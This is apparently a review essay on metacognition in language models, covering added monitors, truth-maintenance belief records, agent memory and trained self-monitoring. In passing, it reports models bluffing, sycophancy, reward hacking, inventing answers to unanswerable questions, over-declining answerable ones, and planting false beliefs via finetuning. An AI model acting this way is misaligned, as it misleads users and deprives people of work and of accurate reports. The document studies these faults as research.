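Seth Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, expects language models to learn metacognitive skills poorly from written text. Text contains many examples of grammar and a fair amount of explicit reasoning, but very little about how the writer managed that reasoning, because people mostly do this automatically and silently. Reinforcement learning may not fill the gap if, as Herd suspects, it mainly selects among habits the model already has.

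Herd's main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about how to approach the problem. The models could do this too, but often didn't when it would have helped, and they kept rechecking claims they had already verified. This was the only direct comparison Herd knew of, and newer systems have long overtaken its strongest model, DeepSeek-R1.

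Herd also cites AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer. Several models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a confident answer. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available to guide what the system does next. Doubt that appears in the reasoning but doesn't affect the answer barely meets that standard.

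However, ordinary training does teach some of this. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) says a system has a capacity for meta-reflection, for a given goal, if it keeps using the best strategy available when someone changes the limits it works under. An experimenter can test for this by adding or removing a limit, such as a shortage of time or memory or a misleading prompt, and seeing whether the system adjusts. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that reward-based training can produce a real but limited capacity for meta-reflection.

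The same test can show the limits of this capacity. When users asked for a picture of a room with no elephant in it, many image models drew an elephant. When users pointed this out, the models often apologised and drew another elephant. Fleig-Goldstein holds that a system can make a single mistake and still be committed to getting things right, but that repeating the mistake after every correction shows any such commitment is weak.

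The evidence suggests that training has taught models to find their errors, but only unevenly so far. The claim that training doesn't teach this is therefore too strong, and it remains unclear how much further training would help.

### From human metacognition to a separate part

The claim about people is easier to accept. Herd's examples include deciding to double-check a sum before answering, pausing in a long problem to ask what to think about next, and making the best case against a conclusion one likes. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. Neuroscientists have also found signals of conflict and error in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. But Herd admits that nobody knows how many such skills people have or how much they matter. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Position* that human monitoring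 sometimes fails.

Samuel Johnson and colleagues argue more broadly for "wise machines", which would use higher-level strategies to regulate how they carry out a task. Ji and colleagues draw on this work to criticise a "capability-first" approach, in which developers focus on fluent and accurate answers and treat functions such as monitoring uncertainty as extras to add later.

The case for making the monitor a separate part needs further reasons, since people do both jobs with one brain and Herd considers training and prompting as well as added components. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, think that producing one token at a time makes it hard for a model to monitor itself as it goes. Brodsky, in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, an article for IBM, reports a more practical reason from IBM researcher Francesca Rossi. If the evaluators are separate, an organisation can use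 different ones in different countries and update them when the rules change, without retraining the model. That is a good engineering reason, but it would hold even if models were excellent at finding their own errors.

### Herd's hopes for alignment

Herd is mainly concerned with AI safety. He worries that researchers will rely on models to help align more powerful ones, and that the models will produce "slop", work that reads well but contains errors that are hard to spot. Sycophancy makes this worse because the models also endorse the researchers' own ideas. A model that routinely checked its reasoning for errors and detected its own tendency to agree should produce less slop and be less sycophantic.

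He also thinks that better metacognition would stabilise alignment. If a model that mostly behaves well is about to cheat on a software test, a check could reveal that the plan conflicts with most of its training and instructions. A check could also stop a model with lasting memory from saving a bad goal that would affect its later behaviour.

Herd says this work is already under way and safety plans should allow for it, but he is not advocating it. The same skills would make models more capable, so dangerous models would arrive sooner. He leans towards thinking the benefits are larger but doesn't claim to know. He also warns that a misaligned system with better metacognition would be more consistently misaligned.

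The claim about sycophancy seems weaker than the one about stability. A model can represent that a user is wrong and still agree if training has rewarded agreement, so monitoring reduces sycophancy only if the control layer acts on the results. Bottman and Oblomkov's models behaved similarly, bluffing while their activations still ranked true conclusions above false ones. In reply to a reader, Herd accepted that rewarding agreement will still cause sycophancy however good a model is at finding correct answers.

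### The object level and the meta level

Most designs for a separate monitor are based on a model that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which oversees the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries instructions back down.

A student learning French vocabulary is working at the object level when they recall the word for "bridge". Judging that they don't know the word well yet is monitoring, and deciding to spend another five minutes on it is control. If the student notices the problem but moves on anyway, the monitoring hasn't helped them learn the word.

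To turn this into software, designers have to decide what the meta level can see, what makes it intervene and what it may change.

### MetaCrit's four agents

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, present a system called MetaCrit, which runs the same language model four times with different prompts. They call each of these runs an agent:

- The brainstorming agent works at the object level. Its prompt tells it to act as an educator and explain the background to the question, and it produces a raw answer, R.
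- The monitoring agent asks whether the question should have a single objective answer, established by science or facts. It produces an assessment, V, but may not rewrite the answer.
- The control agent acts as a critical professor. It reads R and V, considers counterarguments and produces a critique, C.
- The synthesiser reads all three and writes the final answer.

The synthesiser's prompt contains a contradiction test. Hou and colleagues treat R, V and C as sets of claims and pool them as U = R ∪ V ∪ C. They then define

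consensus = R ∩ V ∩ C

conflicts = {(x, y) ∈ U × U : x contradicts y}

For each conflict, the synthesiser keeps the claim with the stronger evidence. It also adds the points of consensus and any useful, undisputed claim that only one agent made. The language model does all of this by following instructions, with no logic program to compare the claims and no lookup of the evidence. Taken literally, the formulas would drop an undisputed claim that exactly two agents share, so they are best read as a summary of the prompt.

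Hou and colleagues keep the monitor separate from the generator because a model that writes and judges an answer in one pass tends to favour its own work. In a separate run, the model is given the answer to examine. They also separate judging from rewriting, so that the system criticises doubtful answers heavily and mostly leaves sound ones alone.

To support this, Hou and colleagues added one sentence, "Distinguish trick questions if needed", to the prompts of eight other methods. They tested the methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, fell from 75.9% correct to 18.2%. They blame criticism that is applied to every answer, whether or not it is needed. But one vague sentence is a poor substitute for a well-designed critique, so the comparison doesn't show how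 much the monitor's position matters.

Removing one agent at a time is a better test. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the full system scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 75.3% without the monitor and 76.6% without the control agent. The model alone, told to think step by step, scored 70.4%. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had less room to improve, rising from 94.3% to 98.8%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, removing the monitor from the GPT-3.5 version lowered the score by only 1.7 percentage points. The smaller drop would make sense if the monitor's question about scientific proof suits TruthfulQA especially well.

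It is also unclear whether the monitor receives the raw answer. In the formal description, it receives both the question and the answer, but the published prompt contains only the question. Hou and colleagues also mention that the brainstorming and monitoring agents could run in parallel because their inputs are independent. If the monitor never receives the answer, it isn't monitoring the object level in Nelson and Narens's sense.

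### Keyword counts and exact checks

Dong and colleagues' system, Meta-R1, adds a small model to a larger reasoning model. Before the larger model starts, the small one lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and what constraints apply. It also rates the difficulty, which determines the reasoning strategy and a limit on length. During the reasoning, the system counts certain words in each chunk of text:

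frequency = (number of listed words in the chunk) / (number of tokens in the chunk)

Words such as "let" and "assume" suggest a step where a factual or mathematical error could occur. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" suggest that the model is changing its approach. If the frequency of either group of words passes a threshold, or if too many chunks have gone by without a check, the small model looks for errors. If it finds one, the system inserts the small model's advice into the larger model's reasoning by setting the probability of each advice token to 1. The larger model then continues as if it had written the advice itself. When the reasoning reaches its length limit, the system forces the larger model to stop and answer.

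SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) is IBM's framework for combining a quick problem-solver with a slower one. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues built a version called SOFAI-LM, described in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), in which a program checks each answer exactly. One task is graph colouring, where each point in a network must be given one of a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points match. The program calculates the share of links whose ends have different colours, and accepts the answer only if that share is 1. Otherwise, the quick model receives a list of the clashes and tries again. After a set number of failures, or if the answers stop improving, the system passes the problem to a reasoning model.

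| System | What it monitors | What triggers intervention | What the controller may change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaCrit | The question and, in the formal description, the raw answer | Nothing in particular, since all four agents always run | The final answer |
| Meta-R1 | How often certain words appear in the reasoning | A high frequency, or too long since the last check | The reasoning itself, its strategy and its length |
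| SOFAI-LM | Whether the answer passes an exact check | A failed check | The next attempt, and which model makes it |

Meta-R1 improved average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points and used 24% to 33% fewer tokens. Most of the saving seems to come from planning and early stopping. When Dong and colleagues removed the monitoring during reasoning, the system used even fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points on one set and 0.7 on another, so catching errors helped a little. The monitoring relies on counting keywords such as "wait" and "assume", which is crude because a model can make a mistake without writing them.

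SOFAI-LM's comparison with a reasoning model mostly shows the value of a reliable checker and repeated attempts. The system solved 42% of graph-colouring problems with 25 points, compared with 2% for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model working alone. In debugging, it solved 70% of Python problems against 37%, and 73% of C++ problems against 40%. But its quick model could make up to 15 attempts with exact feedback on each, while the reasoning model on its own got no feedback.

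Khandelwal and colleagues also tried giving the reasoning model the quick model's failed attempts. This helped with debugging but made graph colouring worse. They suspect that failed attempts help when a repair is local, but hinder when fixing one part may mean changing everything else.

Prompts alone can provide some of the same structure. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) combines prompts for planning, monitoring and evaluation with a controller that sets the level of effort. It reports three times as many successful self-corrections in models with about 8 billion parameters.

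### When a controller pays for itself

Monitoring takes computation, so a controller has to gain more than it costs. Chuprov and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise:

(1/N) Σ [loss(xᵢ, cᵢ) + α · cost(cᵢ)] + β · ‖π‖

For each of N questions xᵢ, the controller π chooses a mode of processing cᵢ, such as a quick answer or long reasoning. The loss is the penalty for a wrong answer, cost(cᵢ) measures the resources the chosen mode uses, and ‖π‖ is the controller's complexity or overhead. The constants α and β set how much weight these last two quantities get relative to accuracy. A system that always uses the same mode needs no controller, so its last term is zero.

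Some invented figures show when the controller is worthwhile. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. Quick answers are wrong on 5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Careful reasoning is also wrong on 5% of easy questions, but on only 10% of hard ones. Each wrong answer adds 1 to the total loss, each quick answer adds 0.02, each use of careful reasoning adds 0.20, and the controller adds 0.02 per question.

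If the system always answers quickly, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, and adding 0.02 for processing gives a total of 0.18. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Policy | Loss | Processing | Controller | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always quick | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Always careful | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.260 |
| Controller spots every hard question, with no false alarms | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.136 |
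| Controller spots 75% of hard questions and wrongly flags 10% of easy ones | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.166 |
| Controller spots 40% of hard questions and wrongly flags 10% of easy ones | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.189 |

The benefits of a perfect controller easily outweigh its overhead. If the monitor raises false alarms on 10% of easy questions, it has to flag at least 54% of the hard ones, or always answering quickly would work better. The benefit depends on the monitor's sensitivity, meaning how well it distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. Flagging every question would catch all the hard ones, but it would use more resources than reasoning carefully every time without a monitor.

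Meta-R1 and SOFAI-LM both save effort on easier problems in roughly this way. MetaCrit doesn't, because it runs all four agents on every question, even though they change some answers more than others. This takes about 4,000 tokens, compared with about 800 for a single step-by-step answer. In terms of the formula, MetaCrit is a careful mode of processing that lacks a controller to decide when to use it.

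### An error about star signs

Hou and colleagues publish each agent's output for the TruthfulQA question "What personality do Libras have?" The brainstorming agent answered that Libras are diplomatic, sociable and fair-minded, though sometimes indecisive. This is wrong because star signs don't determine personality.

The monitoring agent missed this and replied that Libras can differ from one another, partly because astrology also considers the moon and the positions of the planets. The control agent objected that the claims about Libras had no empirical support. This contradicted the raw answer, and the synthesiser accepted the objection. In the final answer, it attributed the description of Libras to astrology and called astrology's claims unproven.

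Hou and colleagues partly credit the monitor, but the monitor's output defended astrology more than it questioned it. The raw answer had already mentioned, near the end, that astrology lacks scientific support, so the model learned nothing new about astrology from the loop. The loop gave that point more weight, which corrected an assertion without clearly revising a belief.

### When the monitor shares the error

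The chance that an error gets past a monitor is

P(uncaught error) = P(generator is wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the generator is wrong)

If the generator is wrong on 10% of questions and the monitor misses 10% of those errors, 1% of answers contain an uncaught error. But if the monitor has the same false beliefs as the generator, it will miss nearly all the errors those beliefs cause, and the rate of uncaught errors may stay close to 10%. Running the same model again with a different prompt may make it less likely to stick to its answer, but can't supply a fact the model lacks.

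Hou and colleagues sorted the 48 TruthfulQA questions that the GPT-3.5 version of MetaCrit got wrong. They found that in 27 cases the agents had converged on the same plausible but false answer. In another 13, the model lacked the relevant fact. For instance, all four agents named Phoenix as the largest American city not on navigable water, but the correct answer was Indianapolis. Because the agents agreed, a contradiction test would not detect this error. In the remaining 8, the agents had identified the issue but the synthesiser resolved it wrongly.

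The final answer can also go against the monitoring agent. When asked where fortune cookies come from, the monitoring agent correctly answered that their origin is disputed, but the brainstorming and control agents both answered the United States, and the synthesiser followed them. Hou and colleagues count this as convergence, although one agent disagreed, and they maintain elsewhere that the synthesiser does not simply follow the majority.

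They also grouped 204 of the questions by which agents objected to the raw answer. The final answer was right 64% of the time when only the monitor objected and 74% when neither agent did. On this evidence, an objection from the monitor alone doesn't help much. These figures may be unreliable, though, because the groups together imply an accuracy of about 80%, well below the 94% reported for the full test.

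A different model may be a better monitor, but only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Meta-R1's monitors are separate models, but they belong to the same Qwen family as the reasoning models they check, so they may share some of their mistakes. SOFAI-LM mostly avoids this problem because its checker is a program. A program can check a graph colouring or run code, but it can't determine whether the origin of fortune cookies is disputed. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is also limited to questions whose answers a program can check.

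The strength of the objection also depends on whether post-training has changed what a model believes or only what it says. If only what it says has changed, the model may still represent the truth, and a monitor could use that. Herd cites evidence that simple classifiers can read from a reasoning model's activations whether its answer is likely to be correct, though they work less well on unfamiliar topics. A monitor that used such a classifier might catch a bluff that looks convincing in the text. But if the belief itself has changed, a monitor with the same weights will probably approve the error. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, so it would probably find nothing wrong with that temperature if it checked its own recipe.

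### The weights stay as they were

A monitor that catches an error usually corrects only the current answer. MetaCrit doesn't train the model, so when the next user asks about Libras, the brainstorming agent starts from the same weights and may write the same description, which the loop would have to catch again. Rossi sees leaving the model unchanged as an advantage, and told Brodsky that retraining isn't the answer to every problem. That view is reasonable if the aim is to enforce a company's policy.

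A separate monitoring layer works less well if the aim is to revise a belief, because a false belief can affect answers that never mention it. Suppose a monitor reliably corrects the baking temperature whenever the cake model states it. The model's false belief could still inflate its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, and a monitor that checks only stated temperatures would miss this.

A defender could reply that the belief belongs to the whole system, including the monitor, so the model's weights don't have to change. This works only if the monitor checks everything the system says and does, and can detect the consequences of an error even when the error itself isn't stated. None of these three systems has passed a test of both abilities.

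SOFAI-LM stores earlier problems with their correct solutions, which the quick model can use as examples. But if one of those solutions later proves wrong, the memory has no record of which others depended on it. Designs that store beliefs together with their reasons are meant to fill this gap.

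## The case for an explicit record of beliefs and reasons

Some researchers propose keeping a system's beliefs outside the model, where people and programs can inspect them, and linking each belief to the grounds for it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. When any of those grounds no longer holds, the system can look up which beliefs depended on it.

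### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The idea is much older than language models. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published the truth maintenance system (TMS), a program that keeps track of another program's reasoning. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its main parts. Each belief is a node, which is IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. A belief that is OUT has no accepted grounds, but it isn't necessarily false. Each justification for a node lists the other nodes that support it.

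Suppose a bakery's planning system has seven nodes, all IN:

| Node | Justification |
| --- | --- |
| A. The recipe book is reliable | Premise |
| B. The bakery mostly makes cakes | Premise |
| C. The log shows six oven repairs last year | Premise |
| D. Cakes bake at 450°F | A |
| E. The ovens run very hot | B and D together |
| F. The ovens need frequent repairs | Either E or C |
| G. The maintenance budget should be high | F |

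The owner then discovers that the recipe book is full of misprints and withdraws A. The TMS works through the consequences:

1. D depends on A alone, so it goes OUT.
2. E needs both B and D, so it goes OUT too, although B is still IN.
3. F loses one justification but keeps the other, the repair log, so it stays IN.
4. G depends on F, so it also stays IN.

Without the repair log, F and G would also have gone OUT. The system keeps the nodes and justifications it no longer uses, so if the book turns out to be reliable after all, it can restore D and E without repeating the reasoning. Slocum and colleagues' cake model had no such record, so they had to question it to find the effects of its false temperature.

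If someone added E as a reason for D, D and E could support each other and stay IN after A was removed. To prevent this, a TMS accepts a belief only if it can trace the belief's support back to premises without going in a circle.

The TMS also uses these links to resolve contradictions. If a thermometer shows that the ovens run at 350°F, the TMS traces E back to A and B and withdraws one of them. An older method, chronological backtracking, would undo the most recent assumption, whether or not it caused the contradiction.

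### Choosing what to give up

Almeida and Casals look to AGM theory to decide whether the system should withdraw A or B. The original theory describes everything that follows from an agent's beliefs, an infinite set that no computer can store. Later versions use a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs an agent holds explicitly. The premises of a TMS are roughly such a base.

Suppose the bakery's system has to give up F. It first finds every smallest set of premises that is enough to imply F. These sets are called kernels, and if we treat the justifications as fixed, they are {A, B} and {C}. It must then remove at least one premise from each:

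K ÷ F = K \ σ({A, B}, {C})

Here K is the belief base and σ is the function that selects what to remove. If σ selects A and C, only B is left.

A TMS can find the kernels from its justifications, after some filtering, but it can't supply σ. Almeida and Casals point out that a justification records what a belief depends on, not how firmly the agent should hold it. Doyle's work mostly relied on rules of thumb to choose which beliefs to give up.

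They propose using AGM as the specification and the older dependency-tracking programs as the implementation. The system would learn its preferences from users or data, and would relax some postulates where exact revision takes too long. They call this a design hypothesis and note that nobody has systematically compared such hybrids with modern logic solvers. Most of the early systems ran only on toy problems.

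### BeliefBank

Language models offer one possible source of the missing preferences, because they give their answers with varying confidence. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used this in an early system built around a question-answering model called Macaw. BeliefBank stores each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and the model's confidence. It also has rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. A solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

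cost = Σ (confidence in each flipped answer) + Σ (penalty for each broken rule)

In the real system, a tuned constant also scales the confidences. One of the model's errors was to say that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Here is a version of that case with invented weights. The model answers "true" to four statements:

- A pine is a tree (0.90).
- A pine is a conifer (0.80).
- A pine is a vertebrate (0.75).
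- A pine is a plant (0.70).

One rule is that trees are plants, and another is that conifers are plants. Breaking either carries a penalty of 1. BeliefBank also has a constraint that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, which it writes as two rules, one in each direction, so breaking it carries a penalty of 2.

| Answers changed to "false" | Cost of flips | Cost of broken rules | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
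| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vertebrate | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plant | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| Plant, tree and conifer | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |

The solver flips the "vertebrate" answer, even though the model was less confident that a pine is a plant than that it is a vertebrate. Comparing only the two conflicting answers would have given the wrong result.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on questions about animals and plants. The solver raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true, from 69.3 to 85.8. The share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. However, the test favoured the solver in two ways. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and inferred the rest with the same rules that the solver used. Macaw's main fault was also accepting too many false statements,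 such as that a poodle is a bathroom, and rules about which categories exclude each other can easily correct these errors.

In a small trial, a person corrected about six wrong beliefs after the first tenth of the questions. This raised the final F1 and consistency scores by two points each, beyond the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves, so the corrections had evidently improved other beliefs too.

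The solver could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because enough weak hints, such as that rats catch mice and have tails, outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat.

BeliefBank also lacks the links between beliefs and their sources that Doyle's system had. As *MemShift* (2026) points out, its rules only link beliefs to one another. If a source proves unreliable, BeliefBank can't find the beliefs that came from it.

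### Turning sentences into logic

BeliefBank's rules came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Its sentences followed simple templates. Ordinary language is much harder to handle. Kassner and colleagues quote a model's successive statements that oxygen is colourless, that it is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Detecting the last contradiction requires identifying "the gas plants produce" as oxygen and recognising that a gas can't be both blue and green.

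They suggest using another neural network to decide when a sentence matches a rule, or asking the language model for the rules, but they expect this to add errors. A wrong rule could do a lot of damage, because the solver would apply it to every belief it seemed to cover.

### When the record and the weights disagree

BeliefBank corrects the record but, like MetaCrit, does not change the model's weights, so Macaw may still answer that a pine is a vertebrate when asked directly. Kassner and colleagues attribute the corrected belief to the whole system, but this attribution again holds only if every answer goes through the record.

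Another method included relevant stored beliefs in each new question. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the question included the reminder that swallows are not fish. Without the solver, these reminders raised the F1 score to 79.5. But wrong reminders caused new errors. Given the false statement that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw stopped classifying it as a dog.

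### Memories that outlive their reasons

The recent work mostly concerns agents that use tools over many sessions and keep notes in an external memory. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that checks a software library and records that it passes. The library depends on a component signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds its old note and goes ahead. The note was true when the agent wrote it, and neither the note nor the request mentions the key.

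The Tether system adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions of the things it depends on. Before the agent reads its notes, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything a verdict depends on has failed, the program changes the verdict from "passed" to "unsettled", much as a truth maintenance system (TMS) moves a node from IN to OUT. The agent can then check again.

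In simulated histories, an agent that stored facts without links between them published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere. With Tether's links, it published 0.3% and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Without the links, the agent still published 25% even with its entire memory in context.

These results depend on recording the dependencies correctly. When users stated a dependency alongside the verdict, the model that wrote the notes recorded 99.8% of them. When they stated it in a separate session, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe items. Extracting dependencies from conversation is still a weak point. *TRACE* (2026) tries to limit such errors by proposing many possible invalidations and then checking each against the original observations. For example, a change of destination might invalidate a travel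 plan, but a conversation about trains doesn't.

Tether also treats every dependency of a verdict as necessary. That suits security checks but not the bakery's repairs, which had two independent justifications. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), checks for alternative support.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a TMS for memories written in ordinary language. It replaces IN and OUT with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms becomes superseded, a recommendation based on that note needs verification, and an earlier decision to book becomes historical only.

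PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. But little of this gain clearly came from tracking dependencies. Stopping changes in one note from spreading to others raised errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question cut accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six old notes, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and the researchers supplied the correct links. A larger memory would test dependency tracking more fairly.

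The experiment showed the effect of deleting old beliefs more clearly. A system that overwrote its notes answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI got all of them right. An agent may need to know what it used to believe and why.

*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a technical summit, describes belief revision theory as not yet connected to language-model agents. This is a fair description of the problem of choosing which beliefs to give up, though it overlooks how much Tether and PACMI draw on Doyle's work. When PACMI classifies new evidence as replacing an old note, it marks the note as superseded without weighing how reliable each one is. A user who insisted that the capital of the UK is Edinburgh might therefore cause a correct note to be marked as superseded.

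### Recording doubt

A memory that stores only firm conclusions can also prevent an agent from finding its own mistakes. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error. For example, if an agent's requests to an online service time out, it may store "the service has failed", stop using the service and never discover that the service was only busy.

Their system, BeliefMem, keeps rival conclusions, each with its own probability p. New evidence of strength Δ in favour of a conclusion changes p to

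p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If p is 0.6 and Δ is 0.5, one observation raises p to 0.8 and a second raises it to 0.9. Evidence for a rival conclusion lowers p to 0.25. Of the systems compared, BeliefMem had the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of simulated household tasks. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a related design in which a language model judges whether new facts reinforce, weaken or contradict an opinion, and the system adjusts its confidence in that opinion.

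A system that stores probabilities still needs to store reasons. BeliefMem's formula treats each observation as independent, so ten timeouts during one brief outage could push the probability of permanent failure close to its limit. A system that recorded where its evidence came from could count the ten timeouts as one piece of evidence.

### Retraining the model on its own record

An informal proposal on an internet forum makes the record the main part of the system and uses language models to maintain it. Each belief would have a probability and written reasons for and against it, which could cite other beliefs. To prevent circular support, each belief would also have a level. Reasons for a high-level belief could cite lower-level beliefs, but reasons for a low-level belief couldn't cite higher-level ones. For example, "this supplier is reliable" could rest on "its last ten deliveries arrived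 on time", but the system couldn't then cite the supplier's reliability as evidence that a disputed delivery had arrived. This rule is stricter than Doyle's and would exclude some reasonable inferences, so the proposal allows a special calculation when two beliefs support each other.

If the system found that its language model had a false or outdated belief, it could retrain the model on the stored list. A supervising model that only people could modify would have to approve the change. No experiments have tested the full design, but retraining would address the disagreement between the record and the weights. Results from synthetic document finetuning suggest that retraining could work for many claims.

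The same results are a reason for caution, because that method also succeeded in planting false claims. Retraining would copy the record's errors into the model and remove a useful check on the record. A model's disagreement with the record gives people some reason to look again, but once the model has trained on the record, its agreement is no longer independent evidence. Levels would not detect this circular support, because it runs through the weights and not through any written reason.

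### Consistent errors

Like MetaCrit's contradiction test, BeliefBank's solver detects only inconsistencies between beliefs. If a model held the false but consistent beliefs that whales are fish, have gills and are not mammals, the solver might correct none of them.

A model can also become more consistent without an external record. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained small models on an artificial language in which simulated authors ranked items. Each author was consistent, but the models roughly learned the majority view on each sentence, and majority views on different sentences can contradict each other. If three authors rank three items as ABC, BCA and CAB, most of them put A before B, B before C, and C before A. The models then wrote out consequences of their own beliefs and trained on the results, which substantially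 reduced the contradictions but used no new evidence about which ordering was right.

Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example across repeated attempts or different wordings of a question. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested the risk directly by applying seven such methods to 108 models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and more often rose. One method, which trains a model to have the same activations with and without a misleading cue, cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

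They suspect the difference comes from how stable each fault is. The models hacked their rewards in many ways, whereas their sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. A model that reliably confirms a user's wrong arithmetic is already consistent, so training it to agree with itself can strengthen the habit.

The risk depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no average effect on versions that Meta had already post-trained. Earlier studies had found that it reduced sycophancy in models whose ordinary answers were mostly sound. Similarly, *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) acknowledges that a model can score well on its test of consistent values while holding values that many people would reject.

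These experiments tested behaviour, not stored beliefs, but a record built mainly from a model's own answers has a similar weakness. It can correct an error the model makes consistently only if some of the reasons it records come from outside the model. Tether's instructions partly address this by allowing the model that writes its notes to record a pass only if the checking tool returned one, not if the model only inferred that the item should pass.

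## The case for training self-monitoring into the model itself

Added monitors and external records mostly leave the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers would rather change the weights, because a model's activations often already contain information about whether its answer is right. Training would then only have to teach the model to use that information.

### Signals the model already has

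Several research groups have trained probes to separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026). In one study, such a probe improved decisions about when a model should use a tool, but the model did not make those decisions itself. The survey finds that signals of this kind often have little effect on what a model does.

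Reasoning models can detect that a problem lacks necessary information and still answer it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a question that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives only the rate that applies after the sixteenth minute. Reasoning models often detect the omission, then assume the missing rate and give an exact price. When Qwen3 4B's reasoning identified a missing premise, the model still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to report when it isn't.

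Models can also learn to report some of their own activations. In neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method for Llama and Qwen models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in a model's activation space, measured where sentences about moral and immoral conduct fell along it, and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 accordingly. Without any change to its weights, the model read a series of labelled sentences and then had to label a new one.

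Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences and worst on directions that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. It fell well short of what an ideal observer could have done with the same activations, so it could apparently report only a small part of its internal state.

This is weak evidence of monitoring, because a model could learn to predict each label from the sentence's meaning alone. The evidence of control is stronger. When the researchers told the models to imitate one of the labels, the models shifted their activations in the right direction. They still did so, though much less strongly, when the researchers supplied the sentence, so the models couldn't choose their own words.

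### Learning how self-knowledge sounds

Rewarding a model for the self-knowledge it reports still rewards an output, so the model could earn the reward by learning to talk like a self-aware system, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff under other rewards.

The simplest shortcut is to say "I don't know" more often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that their developers had fine-tuned to decline questions they couldn't answer. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. In one of them, Trust-Align 7B, accuracy across all answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. If the model had been declining the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the ones it attempted should have risen. Instead it fell, from 60.5% in the model it was built from to 57.4%.

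A useful measure therefore has to separate a model's readiness to claim knowledge from its sensitivity to its own errors, which psychologists calculate as d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

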